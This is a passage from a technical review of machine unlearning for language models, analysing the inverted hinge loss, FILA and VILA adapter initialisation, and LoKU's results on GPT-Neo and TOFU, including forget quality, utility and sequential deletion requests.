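| Probabilities (true / competitor / rest) | Loss | True token | Competitor | Rest, in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 / 0.05 / 0.05 | IHL | +0.135 | −0.0925 | −0.0425 |
| 0.90 / 0.05 / 0.05 | GA | +0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
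| 0.40 / 0.30 / 0.30 | IHL | +0.36 | −0.33 | −0.03 |
| 0.40 / 0.30 / 0.30 | GA | +0.60 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 0.01 / 0.60 / 0.39 | IHL | +0.016 | −0.246 | +0.230 |
| 0.01 / 0.60 / 0.39 | GA | +0.99 | −0.60 | −0.39 |

At the first stage, IHL and GA have similar effects. IHL pushes the true token down about a third harder and gives the competitor more of the upward push, but it raises the rest of the vocabulary almost as much as GA does. The objection that GA spreads its update across the vocabulary is also weaker than it sounds, because GA raises each token in proportion to its probability. If the remaining 5% is spread over 50,000 tokens, each gets an average push of one millionth.

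By the second stage, IHL lowers the true token's score and raises its competitor's, but barely changes the other tokens' scores. GA raises those as much as the competitor's.

Both losses have very small gradients on tokens that the model predicts with near certainty. At p = 0.999, GA's gradient on the true token is 0.001 and IHL's is at most 0.002. Both are therefore slow to begin unlearning strongly memorised text.

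### After the true token has become unlikely

The third stage shows why GA is unstable. The true token's probability is already down to 1%, but GA's push on its logit is ten times as strong as it was at 90%, and the size of this push approaches 1 as the probability approaches zero. Under IHL the push has almost vanished, because it contains the probability p as a factor.

That factor also makes IHL slower. If the competitor always holds half of the probability not assigned to the true token, IHL pushes the true token down harder than GA only while p is above two-thirds. Below that, it pushes less hard, and the gap widens as p falls. Cha and colleagues found that IHL forgot more slowly on TOFU. They attributed this to the loss raising only one replacement token at a time, but the weakening push on the true token probably also contributes.

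IHL keeps changing the model after it has forgotten the token. In the third stage, the gradient on the competitor is still −0.246, and the loss now pushes down the rest of the vocabulary. Cha and colleagues regard this as protection against unnecessary forgetting. But the loss reaches its minimum only when the competitor has all the probability, so prolonged training concentrates probability on one particular replacement.

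If the memorised text names the city where someone was born, a model retrained without the forget set would usually spread its probability over many cities, while IHL would drive the unlearned model towards a single wrong one. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) avoids this because its whole gradient fades, so the probabilities of the replacement tokens stop changing, but unlike IHL it needs the original model's probabilities. With IHL, the retain loss and early stopping have to prevent this overconfidence.

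Replacing the true token with its competitor should help fluency, because the competitor is the model's second most likely token and will often fit the sentence. But training selects each competitor based on the true preceding text. When the model later generates text, it continues from its own replacements, and a series of second most likely tokens may not make sense together.

IHL also treats every position in a passage alike, so it lowers the probability of tokens that are predictable from ordinary grammar, such as "of" after "because", along with those that are predictable only because the model memorised the passage. FILA is an attempt to separate memorised content from general language ability in the weights instead.

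### FILA: choosing what the adapter starts with

FILA has to decide which part of each weight matrix W matters for the forget set but not for the retain set. It measures importance with the empirical Fisher information. For each text x in a dataset D, the developer computes the gradient of the prediction loss L for every entry of W, squares it, and averages over the dataset:

F_ij(D) = average over x in D of (∂L(x)/∂W_ij)²

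If this number is large, small changes to that weight strongly affect how well the model predicts the texts. Researchers in continual learning and model compression had already used this number to decide which weights to protect.

A weight can matter to the forget set just because it matters to all English text. Cha and colleagues therefore divide the forget-set value by the retain-set value, entry by entry, to get the relative Fisher information:

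R_ij = F_ij(forget set) / F_ij(retain set)

A weight that scores 400 on both sets gets a ratio of 1. A weight that scores 4 on the forget set and 1 on the retain set gets a ratio of 4, although it matters far less to the forget set. The formula sets no minimum for the denominator, so a weight that barely affects either set can get a very high ratio.

The squared gradient also gives little weight to the tokens a model has memorised best. When the model gives a token probability p, the gradient on that token's logit has size 1 − p, so a token predicted at 0.99 contributes roughly 2,500 times less to the Fisher information than one predicted at 0.5. Before unlearning, the Llama-2-7B model that Cha and colleagues fine-tuned on TOFU gave forget-set answers an average probability of 0.99, after correcting for length. The importance scores for such a model depend heavily on the few tokens it is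 less sure of. Kim and colleagues separately object that the squared gradient is a biased measure of importance in unlearning.

The next step is to find the rank-r product BA that best reproduces the important part of W. Cha and colleagues write this as a weighted low-rank approximation problem:

minimise over B and A: Σ_ij (R_ij (W − BA)_ij)²

Errors on weights with a high ratio count more, so the best BA reproduces those weights most accurately. If all the ratios are equal, singular value decomposition (SVD) gives the best BA directly. SVD writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each with a size called its singular value, and the r largest pieces form the best rank-r approximation. When the ratios differ, there is no such formula, and finding the best BA takes many iterations for each matrix. This would use up some of the computation that adapters are meant to save.

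Cha and colleagues therefore give each row of W a single weight, the square root of the sum of its ratios:

d_i = √(Σ_j R_ij)

Put these weights on the diagonal of a matrix D. The problem is then to make D(W − BA) as small as possible, and SVD can solve it again. The developer multiplies W by D and keeps the r largest pieces of the result, DW ≈ USVᵀ, where S holds the singular values. Dividing the row weights back out gives the starting adapter:

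B* = D⁻¹US^½

A* = S^½Vᵀ

The last step is to subtract the adapter from the original matrix and freeze the remainder, W* = W − B*A*. The layer then computes with W* + B*A* = W, so the model's output is unchanged before training, as with a standard adapter. Training can then change only B*A*.

A 2 by 2 example shows what the weights do. Let W be diagonal, with entries 3 and 2, and let the adapter have rank 1. Plain SVD puts the larger entry into the adapter:

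BA = diag(3, 0), frozen base = diag(0, 2)

Now suppose the ratios in the first row sum to 1 and those in the second row to 9, so the row weights are 1 and 3. Multiplying by these weights gives DW = diag(3, 6), and the second entry is now the larger. The largest piece has singular value 6, so A* = (0, √6) and B* is a column with entries 0 and √6/3. Their product contains the second row instead of the first:

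B*A* = diag(0, 2), frozen base = diag(3, 0)

Whether a row enters the adapter depends on the size of its weights as well as their importance. The second row enters here because its row weight times its size, 3 × 2, is greater than the first row's 1 × 3. With a row weight of 1.4, its product would be 2.8 and the first row would enter instead, even though the second would still be more important to the forget set.

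The published formulas leave unclear how strongly importance should count. The general problem multiplies each squared error by the square of the ratio, while the version with row weights uses the sum of the ratios, without squaring. The solution printed in the earlier version of the paper also omits the square root, which would make the row weights in the example 1 and 9 instead of 1 and 3. The omission makes no difference in an example this small, but in a real matrix it could change which directions enter the adapter.

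### What one weight per row leaves out

Each row of W computes one of the layer's outputs, and each column handles one of its inputs. A row weight therefore reflects how much an output matters to the forget set, but not which inputs make it matter. Suppose the ratios are 9 and 1 in the first row and 5 and 5 in the second. Both rows sum to 10, so they get the same weight, and the result is the same as with plain SVD, despite the ninefold difference within the first row.

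Summing also lets one extreme ratio dominate its row. A weight with almost no effect on the retain set can have a ratio in the thousands, which would raise the importance of every other weight in the row.

FILA therefore gives priority to certain outputs, then takes the directions in which W already acts most strongly on them. This is less selective than its description as a search for important parameters suggests. Cha and colleagues could have kept some of the information about inputs and still had a closed-form solution. If D contains the row weights and E is a diagonal matrix of column weights, the SVD of DWE solves the problem just as directly.

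### Why this might speed up forgetting

Cha and colleagues expected FILA to speed up forgetting because the adapter would contain the weights most relevant to the forget set. Kim and colleagues similarly say that the initialisation puts forget-set information in the adapter and retain-set information in the frozen base, leaving the two "cleanly disentangled".

The separation cannot be that clean. Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026) object in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* that a single weight often helps represent several concepts. Even if the importance scores were perfect, freezing W* would not confine training to the part of W that FILA selected.

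The first training step shows why. With a standard adapter, only B moves in this step. With FILA neither factor is zero, so both move. If G is again the gradient for the full matrix and η the learning rate, plain gradient descent changes the matrix in use by approximately

−η(GAᵀA + BBᵀG)

In the 2 by 2 example, write g_ij for the entries of G. The change, leaving out the factor −η, is

first row: 0 and 6g₁₂

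second row: 0.67g₂₁ and 6.67g₂₂

According to the importance weights, the first row should be left alone, and its large entry, 3, does stay fixed in this step. But the entry next to it can change nearly as fast as any in the second row, because the first entry of B is trainable even though it starts at zero. Only the retain loss limits changes to the first output, and only for inputs that resemble the retain set.

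The same formula suggests another reason for the speed, unrelated to finding the right weights. The term BBᵀG, which is absent from a standard adapter's first step, lets LoKU's adapter respond to any input direction from the start, as long as the resulting change lies among the outputs that B already reaches. A standard adapter gains this ability only as B grows, and the GPT-Neo runs may have been too short for B to grow enough.

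The starting values are also large, because FILA's adapter begins with some of the strongest components of W. If training shrinks both B and A by 10%, their product shrinks by 19%, so the second output in the example would fall from 2 to 1.62 times its input. The same shrinkage at the start of training would have no effect on a standard adapter's product.

This can work like a higher learning rate. On TOFU, Cha and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser, which rescales gradients so that early in training most entries move by roughly the learning rate at each step. A change in B affects the layer by that change multiplied by A, so a larger A makes each step change the model more.

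FILA's formula can make A larger still. If every ratio in a matrix with 768 columns is exactly 1, the Fisher information favours no row, and each row has a weight of √768, or about 28. The product B*A* is the same as with plain SVD, but A* is about 5.3 times larger and B* is 5.3 times smaller. Unless an implementation rescales the weights first, even uninformative importance scores would make training B take effect faster. The learning rate for LoRA in the GPT-Neo experiment was probably too low, so some of FILA's advantage may come from compensating for that.

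PiSSA, which Meng, Wang and Zhang introduced in 2024 for ordinary fine-tuning, can be used to test these explanations. It uses plain SVD to fill the adapter with the largest components of W and freezes the remainder. Both factors therefore start non-zero, but PiSSA uses no data, so it cannot favour the forget set. FILA with equal row weights would select the same part of W. If PiSSA forgot as quickly as FILA, the Fisher information would be adding little.

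Cha and colleagues cite PiSSA as an inspiration, but the earlier version of their paper compares FILA only with the default random start. Its results therefore cannot show how much of the gain comes from the choice of weights and how much from the size of the starting values. An even better control than PiSSA would be FILA with its row weights shuffled at random, which would keep their overall size but remove their link to each row's importance. A standard adapter with a well-tuned learning rate would show how much of the gain comes from faster learning alone.

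Some indirect evidence comes from VILA, Kim and colleagues' successor to FILA. VILA estimates importance differently but fills the adapter and subtracts it from W in the same way. Xiao and colleagues tested both methods with IHL on TOFU, tuning the training settings for each method. On Llama-2-7B, the log forget quality averaged over three forget-set sizes was −11.3 with the default start, −6.9 with FILA and −7.2 with VILA. On the smaller Phi-1.5 model, the averages were −8.4, −7.4 and −7.8.

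On Llama, replacing the default start helped a lot, while changing how the importance scores were computed made little difference on average. This fits the idea that much of the gain comes from a large non-zero start. But the two methods differed a lot at each forgetting level. VILA was better when forgetting 5% of the authors (−8.2 against −11.2), and FILA was better at 10% (−7.5 against −11.1). The importance scores seem to matter in a given run, though neither way of computing them seems reliably better.

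FILA's effect on GD also suggests that the initialisation strengthens updates as well as directing them. In the TOFU runs of Cha and colleagues, combining FILA with GD reduced model utility to zero at every rank and forget-set size, on both models. This would not happen if the adapter mainly changed forget-set knowledge, but it could if FILA made every update more powerful, especially with a loss that has no minimum. IHL kept utility close to its original level with the same initialisation, so LoKU appears to depend on using IHL and FILA together.

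### Fisher-guided initialisation in ordinary fine-tuning

Later research on teaching models new tasks has tested the choice of directions and the adapter's initial size separately. *Learning in the Fisher Subspace* (Feng, Lin and Kao, 2026) introduced FILet, which also uses Fisher information to choose what goes into the adapter. It makes the opposite choice to FILA, selecting the directions to which the new task's loss is least sensitive. The reasoning is that sensitive directions already contain knowledge the task needs, so they should stay in the frozen base.

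FILet measures how much the loss would rise if the layer's weights moved slightly in either direction along a rank-one matrix uvᵀ, where u is a direction among the layer's outputs and v a direction among its inputs. It approximates this "Fisher energy" as the average squared size of the inputs along v times the average squared size of the output gradients along u. The measure therefore depends on the inputs the layer receives, unlike FILA's row weights.

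In a preliminary experiment on Llama-2-7B, Feng and colleagues divided the singular directions of the weight matrices into 32 groups and used each group to initialise a rank-32 adapter. They scaled the starting values by either the smallest or the largest singular value. Scaling by the smallest gave better results whichever directions they used, and groups with lower Fisher energy tended to do better.

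They then compared six versions of the full method. The table gives average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks for the two Llama models and on seven image datasets for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. Each figure is the median of five runs.

| Directions in the adapter | Scale of the start | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | ViT-B/32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest Fisher energy | Singular values | 80.9 | 84.7 | 68.3 |
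| Highest Fisher energy | Fisher energy | 81.8 | 85.8 | 68.4 |
| Random | Singular values | 81.3 | 84.8 | 68.6 |
| Random | Fisher energy | 82.5 | 86.4 | 68.9 |
| Lowest Fisher energy | Singular values | 81.9 | 85.8 | 68.3 |
| Lowest Fisher energy | Fisher energy | 83.1 | 86.7 | 69.3 |

On the language models, changing the scale made about as much difference as changing the directions. On Llama-2-7B, using the directions with the lowest Fisher energy instead of the highest added 1.0 to 1.3 points, and setting the scale by Fisher energy instead of singular values added 0.9 to 1.2. FILA differs from a standard adapter in both respects, so a reader comparing the two could easily mistake an effect of the scale for an effect of the directions.

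Starting an adapter with large values taken from W is also not an advantage in itself. For Llama-2-7B on the same reasoning benchmarks, Feng and colleagues list an average of 73.8 for PiSSA and 77.6 for standard LoRA. They took both figures from earlier papers, where training settings may have differed. In their own image experiments, PiSSA scored 68.3 and standard LoRA scored 68.4.

FILA's start most resembles the first row of the table, which has the lowest scores on both language models. Those scores are not a reason to avoid FILA for forgetting, because the purpose there is to disturb sensitive directions, and FILA looks for directions sensitive to the forget set relative to the retain set. But LoKU also trains the same adapter on the retain set, where a start that learns poorly could make it harder to repair the damage from forgetting.

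## What LoKU did to forgotten and retained knowledge

Cha and colleagues tested the inverted hinge loss (IHL) and FILA separately and together, so their results show what each contributes. They began with the memorised passages that standard adapters had forgotten slowly and with substantial damage to retained knowledge.

### Loss and initialisation on GPT-Neo

The table compares gradient difference (GD) with IHL, and the default random initialisation with FILA, all at rank 16. The last row for each model shows IHL with all the weights trained. Before unlearning, perplexity was 17.8 for the smallest model, 11.5 for the middle one and 10.4 for the largest.

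| Model | Loss | Training | Epochs | Memorisation accuracy (%) | Reasoning (%) | Dialogue | Pile perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 125M | GD | LoRA, random | 8.6 | 20.6 | 40.8 | 2.5 | 129.4 |
| 125M | GD | LoRA, FILA | 7.4 | 27.4 | 42.0 | 6.5 | 89.5 |
| 125M | IHL | LoRA, random | 11.4 | 22.7 | 41.9 | 6.0 | 32.9 |
| 125M | IHL | LoRA, FILA (LoKU) | 6.0 | 23.9 | 42.2 | 10.1 | 24.0 |
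| 125M | IHL | All weights | 17.2 | 29.2 | 42.3 | 10.3 | 18.1 |
| 1.3B | GD | LoRA, random | 19.3 | 31.4 | 45.0 | 9.7 | 31.8 |
| 1.3B | GD | LoRA, FILA | 7.8 | 23.2 | 44.2 | 5.5 | 54.5 |
| 1.3B | IHL | LoRA, random | 20.0 | 44.6 | 47.1 | 10.2 | 14.9 |
| 1.3B | IHL | LoRA, FILA (LoKU) | 13.0 | 29.6 | 48.3 | 12.1 | 14.7 |
| 1.3B | IHL | All weights | 7.6 | 30.4 | 48.4 | 12.5 | 11.0 |
| 2.7B | GD | LoRA, random | 14.0 | 20.4 | 45.9 | 6.7 | 61.1 |
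| 2.7B | GD | LoRA, FILA | 6.8 | 28.9 | 44.8 | 9.3 | 68.7 |
| 2.7B | IHL | LoRA, random | 17.8 | 26.7 | 49.6 | 8.5 | 22.2 |
| 2.7B | IHL | LoRA, FILA (LoKU) | 10.3 | 28.5 | 49.6 | 10.7 | 16.0 |
| 2.7B | IHL | All weights | 6.6 | 29.3 | 51.8 | 12.9 | 10.7 |

Switching from GD to IHL with randomly initialised adapters cut perplexity by at least half at every model size but slowed forgetting. At 1.3B, every IHL run used all 20 epochs, and memorisation accuracy still averaged 44.6%, well above the 33.3% threshold for counting as forgotten. The 10-gram extraction likelihood fell from 67.6% to 1.7%, so the model could rarely continue the passages unaided, but it still predicted nearly half of the tokens when given the true preceding text.

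FILA made up the lost time. At 1.3B, LoKU reached 29.6% in 13.0 epochs, with the same perplexity as the unfinished IHL runs and better reasoning and dialogue scores. At the other two sizes it cut the number of epochs by over 40% and did less damage. (The average of 10.3 epochs at 2.7B, like the 19.3 for GD, probably leaves out at least one forget set.)

FILA also made GD faster, but the damage was often worse. At 1.3B, perplexity rose from 31.8 to 54.5 and the dialogue score fell by more than 40%. Cha and colleagues explain that FILA accelerates the divergence that gradient ascent already causes. Some of the extra damage at 1.3B may come from overshooting, since the FILA runs ended at a memorisation accuracy of 23.2% and the random-start runs at 31.4%. At 125M, the random-start runs overshot more and also did more damage. The 2.7B results are better evidence against combining GD with FILA.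 There, the FILA runs overshot less but still ended with higher perplexity and lower reasoning accuracy, although their dialogue score was better.

Cha and colleagues call LoKU competitive with full-parameter unlearning, which is fair if the comparison is with full-parameter GD. GD had higher perplexity than LoKU at 125M (54.2) and 2.7B (17.9). But IHL improves full-parameter training too, and full-parameter IHL had lower perplexity than LoKU at every size, including 11.0 against 14.7 at 1.3B and 10.7 against 16.0 at 2.7B. A rise from 10.4 to 16.0 means that the model gives the correct next token about 35% less probability, as a geometric mean. LoKU and full-parameter IHL had nearly equal reasoning and dialogue scores at the two smaller sizes, but LoKU was about two points behind on both at 2.7B.

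LoKU also needed more epochs than full-parameter IHL at the two larger model sizes. The extra epochs roughly cancel the computation LoRA saves on each pass, even before counting the computation for FILA's importance scores, so the main saving for those models is in memory.

### Forgetting invented authors

On TOFU, Cha and colleagues trained Phi-1.5B and Llama-2-7B to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the invented authors, using adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 or 32. This time every run lasted five epochs, with no stopping rule. The learning rate was 2 × 10^−4 for Phi and 10^−4 for Llama.

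GD with FILA reduced the utility of both models to 0.00. GD with random initialisation did less damage, but the damage grew with rank. When Llama was trained to forget 10% of the authors, its utility fell from 0.63 to 0.62 at rank 4 and to 0.38 at rank 32. LoKU kept both models within about 0.02 of their original utility.

The highest forget quality for Llama, 0.33, came from one of the destroyed models, the rank-16 GD and FILA run that forgot 1% of the authors. Its answers shared almost no words with the correct ones on questions about either forgotten authors (ROUGE-L 0.02) or retained ones (0.01). With only 40 questions, the statistical test did not detect a difference from the retrained model.

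LoKU's best result on TOFU was selective forgetting. The table shows Llama after forgetting 10% of the authors, with IHL as the loss in every unlearning run. "Probability" is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, corrected for the answer's length.

| Rank | Start | ROUGE-L, forget set | Probability, forget set | Truth ratio, forget set | Forget quality | ROUGE-L, retain set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
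| – | Original model | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 2.2 × 10^−20 | 0.98 |
| – | Retrained model | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 4 | Random | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 3.7 × 10^−15 | 0.88 |
| 4 | FILA | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| 8 | Random | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 2.9 × 10^−14 | 0.86 |
| 8 | FILA | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 3.6 × 10^−7 | 0.93 |
| 16 | Random | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 5.7 × 10^−7 | 0.89 |
| 16 | FILA | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 8.7 × 10^−10 | 0.91 |
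| 32 | Random | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 1.2 × 10^−8 | 0.94 |
| 32 | FILA | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 3.8 × 10^−5 | 0.90 |

In each FILA row, answers about retained authors stay close to the correct text, while answers about forgotten authors do not. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) did not separate the two groups. At rank 32 it scored 0.47 on the forget set and 0.48 on the retain set, even though its training included the retain loss. Cha and colleagues did not combine NPO with FILA, so these results don't show whether FILA needs IHL or would also work with other losses that have a minimum.

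### Forgetting too little and too much

Forget quality was much less consistent than utility. These are LoKU's scores, as plain p-values with the usual threshold of 0.05.

| Model | Authors forgotten | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-1.5B | 1% | 1.3 × 10^−4 | 3.4 × 10^−4 | 0.0017 | 0.031 |
| Phi-1.5B | 5% | 1.4 × 10^−11 | 3.7 × 10^−9 | 5.0 × 10^−6 | 0.0030 |
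| Phi-1.5B | 10% | 1.4 × 10^−12 | 1.4 × 10^−6 | 0.12 | 0.021 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1% | 1.5 × 10^−4 | 2.6 × 10^−4 | 7.1 × 10^−4 | 0.0041 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5% | 6.9 × 10^−13 | 4.8 × 10^−7 | 0.013 | 0.0074 |
| Llama-2-7B | 10% | 0.29 | 3.6 × 10^−7 | 8.7 × 10^−10 | 3.8 × 10^−5 |

Only two of the 24 runs are above 0.05. Cha and colleagues describe forgetting 1% of the authors as fairly straightforward, but LoKU failed the test at that size on both models.

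On Llama, the best rank falls from 32 to 16 to 4 as the forget set grows, probably because a larger set means more updates. With 32 questions in a batch, five epochs come to about 6 updates for the smallest forget set, 31 for the middle one and 63 for the largest. A higher rank lets the adapter change the model faster, which helps when there are only 6 updates but changes the model too much when there are about 60. In these runs, rank seems to have affected how fast the adapter changed the model more than it limited what the adapter could forget.

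The truth ratio rises as a model forgets, and a run has forgotten too much if its ratio exceeds the retrained model's 0.67. Even the retrained model, which never saw these authors, assigns somewhat higher probability to the correct answers than to the wrong ones, presumably because they fit the questions better. At rank 4, LoKU raised Llama's ratio from 0.51 to 0.65, just short of the target. The ratio reached 0.74 at rank 8 and 0.79 at rank 16, so at those ranks the correct answers had lost some of the advantage they would have in a model never trained on them.

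Cha and colleagues compare this to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. Someone who asked the rank-16 model about both forgotten authors and invented authors absent from its training data might well notice that it treated the forgotten ones differently. The ROUGE-L scores also support this. The retrained model scores 0.40 on authors absent from its training data, because a wrong answer still repeats the author's name and other words from the question. LoKU at rank 16 scores 0.04, so its answers mostly lack even those ordinary words. IHL could easily cause this, since it acts on predictable words too.

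IHL with a random start also overshot, reaching a truth ratio of 0.79 at rank 32, so FILA isn't the only cause. FILA makes the model reach the target sooner and, if training continues, overshoot it sooner. At rank 16, IHL with a random start had better forget quality than LoKU because it had not got as far.

Even the rank-4 run, which passed the test, differs from the retrained model. It assigns almost twice as much probability to the correct answers (0.28 against 0.15), but the answers it generates overlap less with the correct ones (0.30 against 0.40). The test compares only truth ratios, so it cannot detect either difference.

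The plots for ranks 8 and 16 show forget quality peaking during training and then falling, so stopping earlier would have given a much better score. A developer with a real deletion request would not have a retrained model to compare against in deciding when to stop, and Cha and colleagues leave that problem to future work. One workaround would be to write questions about new invented authors and stop training when the model does as badly on questions about the forgotten authors as it does on these. The GPT-Neo experiments used a similar rule, with thresholds taken from unseen text.

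### What model utility leaves out

Cha and colleagues report a negligible change in model utility, and that is true of the aggregate score. When Phi-1.5B forgot 10% of the authors at rank 32, its utility was 0.51, compared with 0.52 before. Here are the nine scores behind those two numbers, each before and after unlearning:

| Questions about | ROUGE-L | Probability | Rescaled truth ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
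| Retained authors | 0.92 → 0.66 | 0.92 → 0.79 | 0.48 → 0.46 |
| Real authors | 0.41 → 0.42 | 0.37 → 0.38 | 0.45 → 0.46 |
| World facts | 0.75 → 0.72 | 0.41 → 0.44 | 0.50 → 0.52 |

ROUGE-L on the retained authors fell by 0.26. A Phi model that has never seen an author scores about 0.43, judging by the retrained model's result on the forget set, so the unlearned model lost about half of the improvement that fine-tuning had produced on the retained authors. ROUGE-L measures wording as well as facts, so some of the loss may be harmless rephrasing, but the probability of the correct answers also fell.

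Utility barely moved because it is a harmonic mean. The effect of a small change in one score is inversely proportional to the square of that score, so a change at 0.37 counts about six times as much as the same change at 0.92. The five low scores for real authors and world facts rose by 0.01 to 0.03 each, which together almost exactly cancelled the effect of the 0.26 fall. The harmonic mean does reveal a collapse like that of GD with FILA, but it is a poor measure for detecting a decline from good answers to moderately good ones.

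The loss on retained authors also occurred in other runs. At rank 32, forgetting just two authors with LoKU lowered Phi's ROUGE-L on the retained ones from 0.92 to 0.71, while utility stayed at 0.52. IHL without FILA kept that ROUGE-L score at 0.90, but the model had also forgotten far less. Two runs on the 10% split allow a fairer comparison, because both reduced the probability of the forget-set answers to about 0.2. IHL with a random start did this at rank 32 and kept a retain-set ROUGE-L of 0.81, while LoKU did it at rank 4, with an eighth of the trainable weights, and kept 0.75. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from forgetting with IHL, and FILA may add a little.

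Llama preserved retained knowledge better. At rank 32, its retain-set ROUGE-L fell from 0.98 to 0.90 when it forgot 10% of the authors, but to 0.81 when it forgot 1%. If Cha and colleagues drew one retain example for each forget example, as Maini and colleagues do, the shorter 1% run trained on at most 200 of the 3,960 retained questions and had little chance to repair the early damage. Maini and colleagues saw utility drop and then recover in their runs with a retain loss.

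Phi kept its knowledge of the wider world but much less of its knowledge of other invented authors, which most resembles what it had to forget. Maini and colleagues found the same order with GD on Llama, where scores fell most for retained authors, less for real authors and hardly at all for world facts. LoKU does much less of this damage than GD, which left Phi with a retain-set ROUGE-L of 0.39 at rank 32. But a company that deletes one customer's records presumably wants the model to keep the other customers' records, and a stable utility score is weak evidence that it has.

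### Several deletion requests in a row

In another experiment, Cha and colleagues removed 128 passages from GPT-Neo 125M in four successive batches of 32. IHL preserved reasoning, dialogue and perplexity better than GD, with the clearest advantage on dialogue and perplexity. LoKU did this while training a number of weights equal to about 1.6% of the model's total. In their discussion, they don't say whether the first 32 passages were still forgotten after the fourth batch.

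Four unlearning requests is also a short sequence. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) ran up to 300 requests on models of up to 14 billion parameters. When they applied plain gradient ascent to Llama-3-8B, accuracy on both the forget set and the retain set collapsed within 25 requests.

*On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) describes a different kind of failure, in which the model keeps its general accuracy but gradually loses the ability to forget. New data may become harder to remove (forward failure), or forgotten data may come back although the model has not seen it again (backward failure). "Plasticity" here refers to a sequence of requests rather than a single unlearning run.

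Shi and colleagues tested five unlearning methods on image classifiers. In some experiments, each request was to forget a random 1% of the training images. By the last request on Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy on the images to be forgotten was on average 33.2% higher than when the same method removed them from a fresh model. In other experiments, each request was to forget a whole class. Two methods that train on random labels kept forgetting new classes fairly well, but the classifiers began to recognise many of the previously removed classes again.

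Their explanation starts from a linear model with a squared loss, trained by gradient ascent. One request changes the weights θ as follows:

θ_new = (I + M)θ_old − b

I is the identity matrix, and M and b depend on the forget set. M can stretch the weights but not shrink them. If all the forget sets share some directions, each request multiplies the weights along those directions by at least 1 + ρ, for some positive ρ, and n requests multiply them by at least (1 + ρ)^n. If ρ is 0.05, this factor is about 1.2 after four requests and about 19 after 60. Something must offset this growth for the model to stay usable. Later updates can avoid the shared directions, which makes new data harder to forget, or push back along them, which undoes earlier forgetting.

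The growth is proven mathematically, but the argument that it leads to the two failures is looser. Some measurements support that argument. As forgetting got worse, the updates became smaller and a shrinking share of each one lay along the main shared direction. Other evidence counts against it. One of the five methods only fine-tunes on retained images, so it has no ascent term to cause the growth, yet it also forgot less and less on Tiny-ImageNet. On a second dataset, CIFAR-100, several combinations could not show a collapse because the method either damaged the classifier or barely forgot anything to begin with.

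Language models have so far shown a different problem over repeated requests, a loss of utility. Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, removed ten TOFU authors from Llama-3.2-1B in five requests. With gradient ascent, the ROUGE-L score on everything the model had been asked to forget up to that point fell from 0.47 after the first request to 0.17 after the fifth. Model utility also fell, from 0.599 to 0.159. When they blocked updates along input directions that earlier requests had used, final utility was 0.461, which suggests that the requests interfere with each other, although the model also forgot less.

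*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi et al., 2025) presents evidence that carrying out unlearning requests in sequence does damage in itself, apart from the amount of data forgotten. At the same level of forgetting, a request reduced utility more when it followed others than when it was carried out alone, and the gap grew with each request.

Unlearning with an adapter can still forget too little or lose too much utility. Belieni and colleagues also tested O³, which freezes the base model, stores all deletions in one LoRA adapter and applies the adapter when a detector classifies a question as similar to the forgotten data. After five TOFU requests, utility was 0.576, close to the original, but a token-level memorisation score had fallen only from 0.97 to 0.84. On questions about real people, O³ forgot well but lost most of its utility.

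LoKU might do better than gradient ascent over a long sequence of unlearning requests, because IHL's gradient on a token shrinks once the token has become unlikely. The linear analysis, in which the gradient grows as the weights move away, does not describe that kind of loss. But random-label training also uses a loss with a minimum, and the two methods that train this way still showed plasticity collapse. Testing this would require running dozens of LoKU requests on a language model and retesting the earliest passages after each one.

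## VILA: correcting the importance estimate and cutting its cost

FILA scores the importance of every weight to decide what goes into the adapter. In August 2025, Kim and colleagues objected that these scores are inaccurate and slow to compute. They are inaccurate because FILA treats the average squared gradient as a variance, which is correct only if the average gradient is zero. Computing them is slow because it requires a gradient for every weight in the model. To forget 10% of the authors in TOFU with Llama-2-7B, FILA took 9.22 GPU hours, while retraining took 2.08. VILA (Variance-based Importance estimation and efficient Low-rank Adaptation) fills the adapter the same way as FILA but computes the scores differently.

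### What the squared gradient measures

For any list of numbers, the average square equals the variance plus the square of the mean. VILA subtracts the squared mean, which leaves the variance:

score(D) = average of g² − (average of g)²

Here g is the gradient of the prediction loss on one text with respect to one weight, and the averages are over the dataset D. The developer then divides the forget-set score by the retain-set score, as in FILA.

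The definition of Fisher information averages over outputs that the model itself generates, so the gradients always have a zero mean. FILA uses the real text instead. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, point out that this common substitute is not an estimate of the Fisher information, and that it measures the spread of the gradients around zero. VILA measures their spread around the mean, which is a true variance but still not the Fisher information.

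If the model has reached a minimum of its training loss, its gradients average to zero over the whole training set, but not necessarily over part of it. Suppose the forget set is 10% of the data and, for some weight, the mean gradient is f on the forget set and r on the retain set. At the minimum, 0.1f + 0.9r = 0, so r = −f/9. The squared mean is 81 times smaller on the retain set than on the forget set, so the correction mostly lowers the forget-set scores.

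The size of the correction also depends on how the code squares the gradients. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) notes that several popular implementations square the average gradient of a mini-batch instead of each example's gradient. Averaging over a batch of b examples divides the variance by b but does not change the mean. If a weight's gradient has mean 2 and variance 4, the average square is 8 for single examples and 4.125 for batches of 32. The squared mean makes up 4 of that 4.125, so VILA's correction would remove nearly all of the batch estimate.

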